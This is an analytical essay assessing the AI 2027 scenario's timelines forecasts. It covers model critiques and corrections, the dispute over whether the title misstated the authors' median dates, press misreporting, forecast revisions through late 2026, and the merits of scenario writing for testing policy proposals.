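In the full simulation, which mixes the curves, Johnson's change moved the median from 2027 to about 2035 but hardly moved the most likely date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the model still gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025 with the 15-nanosecond start. He defends most of the forecast but agreed that this result showed something was wrong.

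The authors first replied that they had implemented the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way" and that nobody should apply it to a sloth, since the reasons for expecting acceleration hold only for capable AIs. In their response to titotal, they added that if doublings get easier as AIs improve, a much weaker AI should also have a longer doubling time. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, which delays the predicted date substantially.

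This is a fair reply to the test, because changing one input alone contradicts the idea behind the curve. But it makes it more important to justify acceleration at a horizon of 15 minutes, and the justification was weak. Lifland later estimated how much harder some doublings are than others, without first working out what the estimates would imply for the curve. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied about 30% less. Lifland concluded that the curve accelerates too aggressively at short horizons relative to long ones, and expected substantial acceleration to start only when AIs can do tasks lasting weeks or months.

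METR's 11 measurements were too few to determine the shape of the trend. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, without endorsing any of them. With the thresholds Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen, superhuman coders arrived within a year on the fastest curve and never on the slowest.

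The forecasters liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog. They rely more on an argument from principle, which is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the trend must have become faster than exponential at some point. Even if that is right, it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and a forecaster needs both to name a year.

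### Varying the inputs

Readers can test how many digits of a forecast to believe by varying each input across the range the forecaster considers plausible, holding the others fixed, and recalculating. If a digit changes, the evidence doesn't support that level of precision. Zvi similarly says that modellers need to justify a choice only if it affects the outcome.

The table applies this check to the simpler model, using Lifland's medians and ranges except in the last two rows. It gives the number of months from March 2025 until an AI reaches the required time horizon. For simplicity, it leaves out AI's help with research and the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast.

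| What changes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 months | 37 months |
| Required horizon, from 1 month to 1,200 years | 42 to 104 | 28 to 41 |
| First doubling time, from 2.5 to 9 months | 41 to 147 | 21 to 74 |
| Acceleration of 5% or 15% per doubling instead of 10% | Does not apply | 51 or 28 |
| Starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds (Johnson's test) | 234 | 45 |

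Even if the shape of the curve were certain, uncertainty about the required horizon or the first doubling time would move the date by more than a year. Choosing the other curve moves the central date by three years. The inputs therefore don't support a specific month or even a specific year. The full model also includes AI's help with research, which brings the dates forward. Its original median with Lifland's inputs was August 2027, but "August" had no more support than the months in the table.

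Lifland and Jurkovic did much of this checking themselves by varying most inputs together in their simulation. But in the April 2025 version they fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes and the acceleration at 10%. The 10% figure strongly influenced the early dates, so the published ranges understated the forecasters' uncertainty. An update on May 7, 2025 gave the acceleration a range and made it more likely to begin at longer horizons.

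The same update shows that a model can have the wrong structure, so varying its inputs isn't enough. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research added 13 months to the median, more than any other change. About five weeks after publication, the changes together moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. Lifland warned that the simulation was not accurate to within a month or two, so someone who accepted every assumption could still get a different month by running the program again.

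Titotal's work also led the authors to find a coding error. In the model, AI's speedup of research rises from 1.1 times in 2025 to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland meant the speedup to be 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the error made it 3.06. Correcting that error alone moved the median date nine months later.

### What the authors conceded and defended

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. According to the response to titotal, all the corrections together moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and reduced the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The response calls this a substantial change but says such revisions are normal in a young field, and it rejects titotal's description of the model as "bad".

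The forecasters' main defence is that everyone relies on some estimate of when AGI will arrive, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. Titotal wrote that people should not base life decisions on a model that lacks both a strong theoretical justification and a good test against existing data. Lifland answers with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a great deal at the start and pays off over a career. A person who ignores AGI when deciding is in effect assuming it is far away, and one who avoids all costly commitments is assuming it may be near. The forecasters add that publishing the model shows readers the reasons for the forecast and lets critics find the errors.

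Zvi argues that nobody can predict anything that involves human behaviour as accurately as a physicist predicts the path of a spacecraft, but people have to make decisions anyway. He calls the forecast precise only in the sense that it has a median, which the authors stated. He does not think they put much probability on that exact date. He also agrees with titotal that the model included too little uncertainty, and considers this a common fault in AI forecasts.

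These replies justify publishing rough probabilities, but not predicting specific months. Publishing the model was useful as its authors hoped, because strangers found its errors within weeks, which they could not have done with an unexplained hunch. A prospective law student might decide differently if the chance of AGI during the degree were 30% instead of 10%, but knowing whether it would arrive in March or June would not help. Titotal advised choosing plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The model's authors agree, and add that such plans must also work if AGI comes soon.

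### Precise statements with their uncertainty elsewhere

The AI Futures Project gives three reasons for starting its tabletop exercise in April 2027, the last period it considers "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It thinks major government intervention is unlikely before anyone builds an automated research engineer, AI companies are unlikely to become secure enough to stop China soon, and the race to AGI seems to be tightening. After April, governments start to consider extreme moves.

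All three reasons concern the conditions when the superhuman coder arrives, not the date. The remark is best read as a conditional prediction that, whenever a company builds a superhuman coder, China will be able to steal it and governments will not yet have intervened. It also means that the authors do not regard the events from May to October 2027 as robust, although they give each month its own heading.

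The forecasters' numerical ranges are much wider than the story suggests. In April 2025, after allowing for factors outside the models, Jurkovic's 80% range for the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to 2040, and Lifland's ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined range from 2027 to beyond 2050. In the AI Futures Model, which replaced the original models in December 2025, the 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence are more than 100 years apart for both Kokotajlo and Lifland. Someone with such a wide range can still think superintelligence could well arrive within a few years, because most of the width comes from the possibility that progress stalls.

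The authors published these ranges, and the scenario itself includes warnings about its later predictions. But the ranges for the superhuman coder are in a separate supplement, which had no note explaining that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" until the authors added one in December 2025. Lifland had hesitated to add such a note because he feared that readers unused to this kind of forecasting would dismiss the model as useless, though he admitted that this might be a rationalisation.

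One graph shows how this separation can mislead. The scenario's website plotted METR's measurements with a smooth curve that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Alexander later shared versions of the graph and cited new test results in support of the forecast. But the authors had drawn the curve using a simpler formula instead of the supporting model. The formula was meant to make each doubling 15% quicker instead of 10%, and they had also made a coding mistake. They apologised, corrected the graph and conceded that it may have conveyed more precision than they intended. They added that the faulty curve set a higher standard for 2025 than the model did, so comparing new results with it understated their case. But people who saw the graph on social media saw one line with no range, and were unlikely to see a warning in a supplement.

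A useful test of an exact number is whether someone who sees only that number would come to believe something its author rejects. The Gallup figure isn't misleading in this way, since a reader would conclude, as the authors do, that few people will name AI. But a single curve ending in March 2027 is misleading because it looks like an extrapolation that the data support to the month. A story would become unreadable with a range after every event, but a graph or side panel has room for one beside each number.

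## The objection that the title 2027 misstated the authors' own forecasts

AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, when none of its authors had a median forecast as early as 2027. Some critics think the title misled readers about what the authors believed. Others expected it to discredit warnings about AI as soon as 2027 passed without a catastrophe. Whether the title misled readers depends on what the authors believed and disclosed at the time, while any damage to their credibility depends on how people have reacted since.

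### What the authors expected in April 2025

The authors' dates are easy to confuse because they refer to different milestones. The team defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The superhuman coder would come before AGI. An "intelligence explosion" is a feedback loop in which AIs that do AI research build better AIs, which then do the research even faster.

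| Forecaster | Milestone | Median in April 2025 | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | 2027 |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | March 2027 |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | 2027 |
| Alexander and other team members | Intelligence explosion | Later in the 2020s or early 2030s | 2027 |

The dates for Kokotajlo and Lifland come from a history of their forecasts that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026. The last row comes from Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten. Lifland's forecast was later than the medians from the two versions of the model he had helped build, which were 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. He thought the models might have left something out or used a poor framework, and other methods seemed to him to point to later dates. He then added a year to get from the superhuman coder to AGI.

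Kokotajlo defends the year on the grounds that 2027 was his mode, the single most likely year, even though his median was later. Lifland made a weaker claim on AXRP, saying that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely one.

Kokotajlo's two statements together narrow down what he believed. If 2027 was his most likely year for AGI, he cannot have given 2028 a higher probability than 2027. And if his median fell in 2028, then 2027, 2028 and all earlier dates together had at least a 50% chance. Call the probability of AGI before 2027 *e* and the probability of AGI during 2027 *m*. Then

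e + 2m ≥ 50%, and therefore e + m ≥ 25%

The lead author must have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 25% or more but below 50%, since otherwise his median would have been 2027. His own forecast therefore implied that AGI would probably not arrive by the end of the year in the title.

Lifland thought a slower outcome was even more likely. He has since described the scenario as roughly his 80th percentile for speed, which leaves about a one-in-five chance that reality would move at least as fast. Alexander had suggested the same figure to readers at launch, but it cannot have been exactly right for Kokotajlo. If Kokotajlo had put only 20% on AGI by the end of 2027, a median in 2028 would have required at least 30% on 2028 alone, making 2028 his mode instead of 2027.

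### Why the story stayed in 2027

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022, and it was still 2027 when Lifland wrote the first draft in January 2024. Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on Zvi's post that he based this date on arguments about how much AIs would gain from more training on long tasks, and on a crude early version of one of the models the team later published. Lifland's median at the time of the draft was 2038. The team used Kokotajlo's date because the scenario was ultimately supposed to present his view, and Lifland has said that giving one person the final say seemed better than designing it by committee.

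The two men's forecasts then moved towards each other. By December 2024, Lifland had moved his median earlier, to 2032, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected and partly because AIs did better than he expected on a test of research engineering. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median later, to 2028. He said the main reason was the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing, which starts from an estimate of when AIs will master a standard test and adds time for the gaps between that test and real work.

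Kokotajlo said the team considered moving the whole story back by a year but decided against it because the rewriting would have taken a lot of time and the implications would have been much the same. He added that they would have rewritten it if the modelling had made 2027 implausible. Alexander wrote in the launch post that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and that it "would be annoying to change".

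Lifland has since said that it would have been reasonable for him to push for a date between his and Kokotajlo's. He didn't really consider it, because 2027 seemed plausible enough and Kokotajlo was leading the project. He also saw some value in telling people that things could get strange very soon, though he is not sure this affected his decision.

The work of rewriting is a decent reason for leaving the story's dates unchanged. A one-year difference is small compared with the uncertainty in everyone's forecasts, and a reader learns much the same whether the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 or March 2028. But this doesn't justify keeping the title, which the team could have changed in a minute without touching the story.

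The team chose the title by an internal survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his unfinished 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like". His second was "Crunchtime 2027". His third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", left out the year, but its proposed web address was superintelligence2027.com. He recalls that earlier discussions had convinced him that the title should be short and include "27". He now thinks that, of his three choices, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better than the title they used, and he made it an unofficial subtitle when he posted the scenario to a forum.

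Defenders of the title point out that "AI 2027" sums up the story accurately. One participant in the discussion noted that the scenario has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence is like, so Kokotajlo's alternative title would have led readers to expect more on the subject than the story delivers. Another thought that no other title would have attracted as much attention. Both points may be true, but a title that sums up a story accurately can still mislead readers about what its authors expect. The team had presented the story as its best guess, so readers had reason to take the title as a forecast as well as a summary.

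### What readers could find out

The authors disclosed the difference on the day of publication. They wrote in the scenario's first footnote that they disagreed somewhat among themselves, that "our median AGI arrival date is somewhat longer" than the one in the story, and that the story depicted "something like our mode". They referred readers to the timelines supplement. Alexander subtitled the launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and gave Kokotajlo's median in the text. Kokotajlo also posted about it on social media and explained the difference between median and mode to Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist who interviewed him.

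A careful reader could therefore have learned that 2027 was not the median year for any of the authors, and some did. The June 2025 critique by titotal said so. But the footnote gave no dates. The supplement had a table of overall forecasts for its writers, Lifland and Jurkovic, but not for Kokotajlo, as far as he could remember. Lifland has also said that the chart the team circulated most showed a model's output, with a median in late 2028 for the superhuman coder, because they had no time to make a similar chart of their overall forecasts. He accepts that this may have been a mistake, since it made the team look as if it expected AI sooner than it did.

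Even Zvi, who analysed the forecasts at length, was wrong about when Kokotajlo changed his median. He wrote that Kokotajlo had moved it from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. Kokotajlo replied that he had moved it before publication, and quoted the footnote. He then noticed that the footnote did not give 2028 as his median. Kokotajlo himself had to check what he had disclosed, so a casual visitor to the website had little chance of working it out.

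The mass media gave the year far more prominence than the caveat. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* six weeks after publication, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, and the transcript ran under the heading "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The authors are not responsible for that wording, since editors write headings to attract attention, but it is a natural heading for a forecast called "AI 2027".

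*AI 2027* added a paragraph to its foreword on November 22, 2025, almost eight months after publication, "to prevent misunderstandings". The authors wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". This moved the caveat from a footnote to the opening page. The wording was still vague, because "somewhat longer" covered both Kokotajlo's one-year difference and Lifland's four-year difference.

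The title was misleading in that someone who saw only the title would probably have concluded that the authors expected AGI in 2027, which none of them thought more likely than not. It was not dishonest, since the authors published the correction at the same time, but they put the correction where few people who saw the title would see it.

Lifland disagrees, and has argued that using the modal year is fine as long as it lies roughly between the forecaster's 15th and 85th percentiles and the forecaster is transparent about it. That rule is sensible for choosing when to set a story but too permissive for a title, because forecasters' ranges are so wide. Lifland's own 80% range for the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, so his rule would have allowed titles with dates decades apart. The rule therefore depends mainly on transparency, and a title has no room for explanations. One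 critic suggested "AI2027-2047" instead, adding that even this would understate the uncertainty.

### The cost to credibility

In April 2025, the month of publication, a commenter called Randaly objected that events would falsify the warning just before people needed it. The authors' medians strengthen this argument. If AGI was most likely to arrive a year or more after 2027, the public would probably see the predicted year pass without it, lose interest, and then face the real danger with its best-known warning already discredited. Another critic said people in 2028 would probably regard the scenario as they had regarded the 2012 apocalypse theory in 2013. Lifland called this a very reasonable concern and accepted that the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at launch or taken the time to move the story later.

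Yudkowsky objected more harshly, writing that the title meant "sacrificing credibility come 2027" to pose as a prophet, for a short-term gain at the expense of more cooperative people. He had long told people to stop trading their predicted dates for AGI, which he likened to astrological signs, and he thinks it is better to admit ignorance than to publish a wrong estimate.

Yudkowsky also said he had not complained at the time because he expected it to have no effect. This surprised Kokotajlo, who was fairly confident that the team would have chosen a different title if Yudkowsky had objected before launch. The team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project, before it had a title. Yudkowsky then conceded that staying silent might have been his error. Their exchange suggests that the team was not strongly attached to the year and had underestimated how much it would matter.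 Kokotajlo also wrote in his comments to Zvi that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the difference between a mode and a median.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the predicted dates were too early but told Kokotajlo not to worry about the title. He argued that nobody would hold it against the authors if AI had advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still expected it to remain a normal technology. If AI had not advanced that far, he argued, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped.

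Barak is probably right about those two outcomes. The title could still matter if progress by the end of 2027 is fast but experts disagree about what it means, because one side could then easily use the missed date as an argument. His reply also assumes that people will wait until the end of 2027 to judge the forecast, but some judged it earlier.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He said that the team's forecasts had been later than 2027 at publication and were now a bit later, and that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated this as a retraction. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry and felt he had been "sold a bill of goods".

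The title made the change in forecast look bigger than it was. Anyone who took 2027 for the authors' forecast saw it slip by three years in seven months, while Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two. But two years is still a large revision in seven months, and an official who had relied on the earlier date would have had some reason to be annoyed, even if he had read the footnotes.

Marcus went further, writing that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade, and that it was not coming during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's new median of 2030 means roughly even odds of AGI by then and a substantial chance before 2029. It supports at most a weak version of the claim about the decade, so Marcus's reading of the forecast was also overconfident. He also claimed that the United States had built its entire national AI policy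 around the idea that AGI was imminent. His evidence was his impression that the White House takes its cues from podcasts that had promoted the scenario, but he didn't identify a policy that depended on the year 2027.

The title may also have helped. One commenter argued that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious risk that may arrive much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. Lifland thinks many readers did change their minds in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come quickly. But he said on AXRP in 2026 that the name contributed to readers focusing on dates more than the team had expected, and that some fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median. A commenter replying to Zvi's post doubted that this focus should have surprised anyone, since Alexander's launch post had made dates so central.

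Nobody has measured how many people took the possibility of early AGI more seriously because of the title, or how many dismissed the subject after November 2025, so it is impossible to say whether the title did the authors' cause more good than harm.

### The press stories of January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the team replaced its original models with a new one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming about three to five years later than the old models had. The change was mainly in the model's output and came in significant part from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point.

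Several newspapers reported the revised forecast as a new date for the end of the world. The *Guardian* and the *Irish Examiner* both used the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", with the *Guardian* adding "Leading" at the start. The *Irish Examiner* article contrasted the 2030s with 2027 and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It then quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the team's forecasts were already later than 2027 when the scenario was published, which undermines the contrast.

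Later in January the AI Futures Project published a list of the errors it had found in such stories:

- The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027.
- The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old modal year with a date from the new model. The *Post* also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median.
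- The same four papers attributed the date on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's inputs.

Comparing a mode with a median creates an apparent delay even if the forecaster has not changed his mind. The date from the new model added to the confusion because it was a third statistic, produced by running the model once with every input set to its median value. This result can differ considerably from the median of thousands of runs with varying inputs.

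The forecasters' median dates for AGI did move later, but by less than the seven years a reader would get by comparing 2027 with 2034. If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the team assumes in its records, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, from mid-2028 to December 2030. Lifland's moved by three and a half years, from mid-2031 to January 2035.

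The team accepted part of the blame, writing that the comparison was tricky to get right because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Journalists had also kept assuming that the date shown on the website was Kokotajlo's, even though a note beside the graph attributed it to Lifland, so the team changed the site to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

### Later until January 2026, then earlier

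The table shows each man's median AGI forecast over time, starting with the first draft. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the change only as about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
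| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Only a small part of the shift to later forecasts during 2025 came from time passing without the event. Lifland attributed his July change to corrections to the timelines model and to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He changed his forecast again in November because of early results from the new model.

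In April 2026 the forecasts began to move in the other direction, toward earlier dates. The medians for the full automation of programming moved by about as much as those for AGI. The team now called the programming milestone the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human programmers if it had to choose. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

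By August the team was no longer relying on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that the factor was 2, that an automated coder would correspond to 20, and that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which leads to May 2028. His overall forecast, which also used other methods and the full model, was earlier:

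| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates are for automated programming, not AGI, and they assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The equivalent milestone in the story came in March 2027. As of August 2026, Kokotajlo's median was eight months later than that, and Lifland's was almost three years later.

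The largest change came on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their forecasts had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%.

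The November update's title says that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen "in 2027 After All". All its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. The authors' simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their existing model gave a median of February 2027 once they discarded the runs that didn't match the new estimate of the speedup. Their probabilities for AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

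### Judging a 2025 title by a 2026 forecast

An intelligence explosion in 2027 would show that Kokotajlo's modal year was a good guess, but it would not make the title an accurate report of his forecast, because he thought a later date more likely when he published the scenario. Suppose a weather forecaster gives Tuesday a 35% chance of the first rain of the month, more than any other day, but expects the rain to come later in the week. If a newspaper prints "Rain on Tuesday" and it does rain that day, the newspaper was right about the weather but still misreported the forecast.

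The authors' return to 2027 is weaker evidence than the event itself would be, because it is a forecast prompted by a measurement in late 2026 that surprised them. Before that measurement, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to December 2030 despite the arguments that led him to choose 2027 in 2024.

Bad news for the forecast in November 2025 could not make the title unfair, for the same reason that good news in November 2026 cannot make it fair. Marcus and Krishnan reacted to a change in the authors' dates, but forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes. The title was at fault from the day it was published, because Kokotajlo's median was already 2028.

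Randaly's and Yudkowsky's warnings about credibility differ because they were predictions. The return to 2027 makes it less likely that the year will pass uneventfully and embarrass the authors, but does not rule it out. This is partly because the new forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, while Lifland and colleagues urge companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most capable AIs. If companies did so and no superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, people who knew only the title would count that as a failed prediction.

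Some of the damage Randaly feared had already happened by then, and earlier than he had suggested. In November 2025, more than two years before the end of 2027, people were saying the warning no longer held. Twelve months later its authors issued their most urgent forecast yet, and some of the readers they had to reach remembered the headlines about a postponement.

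## The authors' case for writing one concrete story

Kokotajlo and his colleagues believe they learned more by writing a story than they would have by publishing a table of probabilities, because the writer of a story has to decide what happens next and how everyone involved reacts. A table would have avoided most of these objections.

### What a writer has to decide

Kokotajlo first argued for dated stories in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He complained that most serious discussion of AI's future concerned abstractions, such as how fast economic growth would accelerate. He also thought that most authors choose a story's ending first and write backwards from it, while real events run forwards. He quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who wanted someone to state the size of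 the world economy in every year up to an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he couldn't write even one consistent account like this unless the explosion was ridiculously fast.

A forecaster can say "20% by the end of 2027" without deciding who builds the AI, whether the government knows about it or what rival companies do in the meantime. Nobody can tell from the number whether the forecaster has considered these questions. Someone writing a story has to answer them or leave gaps that a reader can see. Kokotajlo wrote that constantly asking what would really happen made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". At several points he kept an event he found implausible because he could think of nothing better.

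So he found the gaps in his knowledge by writing. His readers couldn't find them as easily, because the events that filled those gaps were narrated as confidently as the rest.

The second argument is that a concrete story can be checked for missing reactions. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggested asking, at any point in a story, whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If it isn't, the writer has overlooked a good move that somebody could make. Tabletop exercises help find these moves because each player looks after one role. An author can leave China idle for six months when the plot requires it, but a person playing China will keep pursuing its interests.

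A commenter on the post objected that governments don't reliably follow their interests, citing President Trump's tariffs and export controls. Max Harms of MIRI had similarly complained that AI 2027 assumed too much sanity and predictability from the Trump administration. Under the post's approach, a scenario can include ignorance and poor coordination, but the writer should state them openly. This rule is reasonable, though it doesn't help anyone predict what an erratic government will do.

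### "Win the race", and then what?

"Scenario scrutiny" is the AI Futures Project's name for testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it works. One of its examples, taken from Gwern's essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, is the common American goal of building AGI before China does. The essay asks supporters of the race what they would do after winning it.

Gwern considers what the United States might do with AGI if an American company built it while China was a year behind. In this scenario, the United States publicly demonstrates its AGI. China's leaders realise how badly they have misjudged the situation, declare a national emergency and put everything into catching up. For a year, only the Americans have AGI, with millions of copies to put to work.

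They could do nothing and enjoy economic growth of 10% or more, but China would have its own AGI a year later and their lead would be gone. They could buy China off by licensing the technology to it, but that would give away their advantage. They could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, but anyone writing that scene would notice that China has a veto in the Security Council. Or they could use their AGIs to hack and disable China's AI projects, stopping just short of nuclear war. This might preserve the lead, but the writer would have to decide how a nuclear power would respond to the attack, and whether it would strike before being attacked.

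That last problem changes the earlier part of the story. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander compares superintelligence to a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The country that gets it first has a strong incentive to use it at once, and the country about to come second has a strong incentive to prevent that, perhaps by striking the leader's data centres. China's best move may therefore be to act before the Americans have won. The slogan "win the race" omits the plan this implies, which is either to overpower a nuclear-armed state that can see the plan coming or to use that danger to negotiate a deal. Someone might defend either plan, and Alexander calls the deal the best case.

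Supporters of the race have a partial answer. If AI improves as fast as it does in AI 2027, even a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in ability, and the winner might disable its rival quickly and without much violence. But this also gives the rival more reason to strike early. Another possible answer is to ask the AGIs for a plan, but Gwern replies that this doesn't help if the government is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work. His example is John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow, which could in theory have preserved the American nuclear monopoly but was never going to happen.

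Gwern reached all of this in a few paragraphs of argument, without characters or dates. *Contain and verify*, an essay by a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, also starts from the point that being first to powerful AI is not enough. Anyone can ask "then what?" about a plan they already doubt, but writing a scenario forces the writer to ask it at every step, including the steps that nobody thought were a problem.

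### When a proposal fails the test

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* does the same with laws that would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. It places such a law in October 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese company is two months behind. Liability might have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it doesn't help with this decision.

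A supporter of liability could reply that they are worried about criminals misusing AI, and that courts would still exist afterwards to award damages. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply, and says the two sides could then discuss which future is more plausible. It also accepts that a modest policy needn't solve the whole problem. But these concessions mean a proposal can fail simply because of the story chosen to test it. Liability does badly in AI 2027 partly because the authors wrote a future in which the decisive events happen inside one company within a few months.

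Passing the test proves even less, as the post acknowledges. It compares a scenario to the blueprint and structural calculations that a construction firm submits with a bid. A client should require them, but they don't entitle the firm to the contract. The comparison somewhat overstates what a scenario can show, because engineers can check a blueprint against known laws of physics, while a scenario's author decides how the other actors behave and can make them cooperate.

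Suppose a skilled writer can produce a plausible success story for 95% of good proposals and 60% of bad ones. If the writer succeeds, the odds that the proposal is good are multiplied by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. If the writer fails, the odds are divided by 0.40 ÷ 0.05, or 8. On these invented figures, scenario scrutiny is good for rejecting proposals but poor for choosing among those that pass.

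### Two drafts that changed the authors' minds

The team's best evidence comes from stories that ran into problems as they wrote them. The first was the happy ending with a long slowdown. Because the Chinese company is so close behind, a longer pause would require either an attack on the Chinese project or a last-minute treaty, and AI 2027 treats both as extreme and unlikely. Lifland said on AXRP that it was very hard to make the geopolitical assumptions needed for things to go well if solving alignment takes a long time. He thought this was valuable to learn.

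The published slowdown therefore depends on a few months being enough. Lifland says all the authors would agree that the people in that ending could not be very confident of success. MIRI's Harms went further, saying the ending was full of "wildly optimistic miracles", but praised it as an exercise in hope.

A failed draft may show that an outcome is unlikely, or only that a few writers couldn't imagine it. Much of the difficulty here came from the starting point. The team was trying to begin a long pause seven months after the first superhuman coder, with a stolen copy already in China. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 sequel, does tell a story in which the two governments delay superintelligence by ten years, though it is a recommendation and not a forecast. The failed draft therefore suggests that late 2027 in the original story is a bad time to start arranging a long slowdown,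 not that one is impossible.

The second case comes from drafting the sequel, in which the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for each country to verify that the other was keeping its promise, and that much of this technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, which they called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. The AI Futures Project says this changed its policy priorities as well as the plot.

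Simple algebra shows why verification matters so much. Suppose a country gains G by secretly breaking the pause, loses L if the other side catches it, and has a probability p of being caught. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain from cheating is nine times the loss from being caught, inspectors have to catch at least 90% of attempts for cheating to have no expected benefit. A lead in superintelligence could be very valuable, so inspections would have to be very reliable.

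People can work this out without a story, and arms-control negotiators have worried about cheating for decades. But the formula contains no dates. The writers noticed the timing problem because their story placed the treaty before anyone would have built the equipment to enforce it. A dated story has this advantage over a general argument, though someone drawing up an ordinary project schedule for the treaty would probably have found the same clash.

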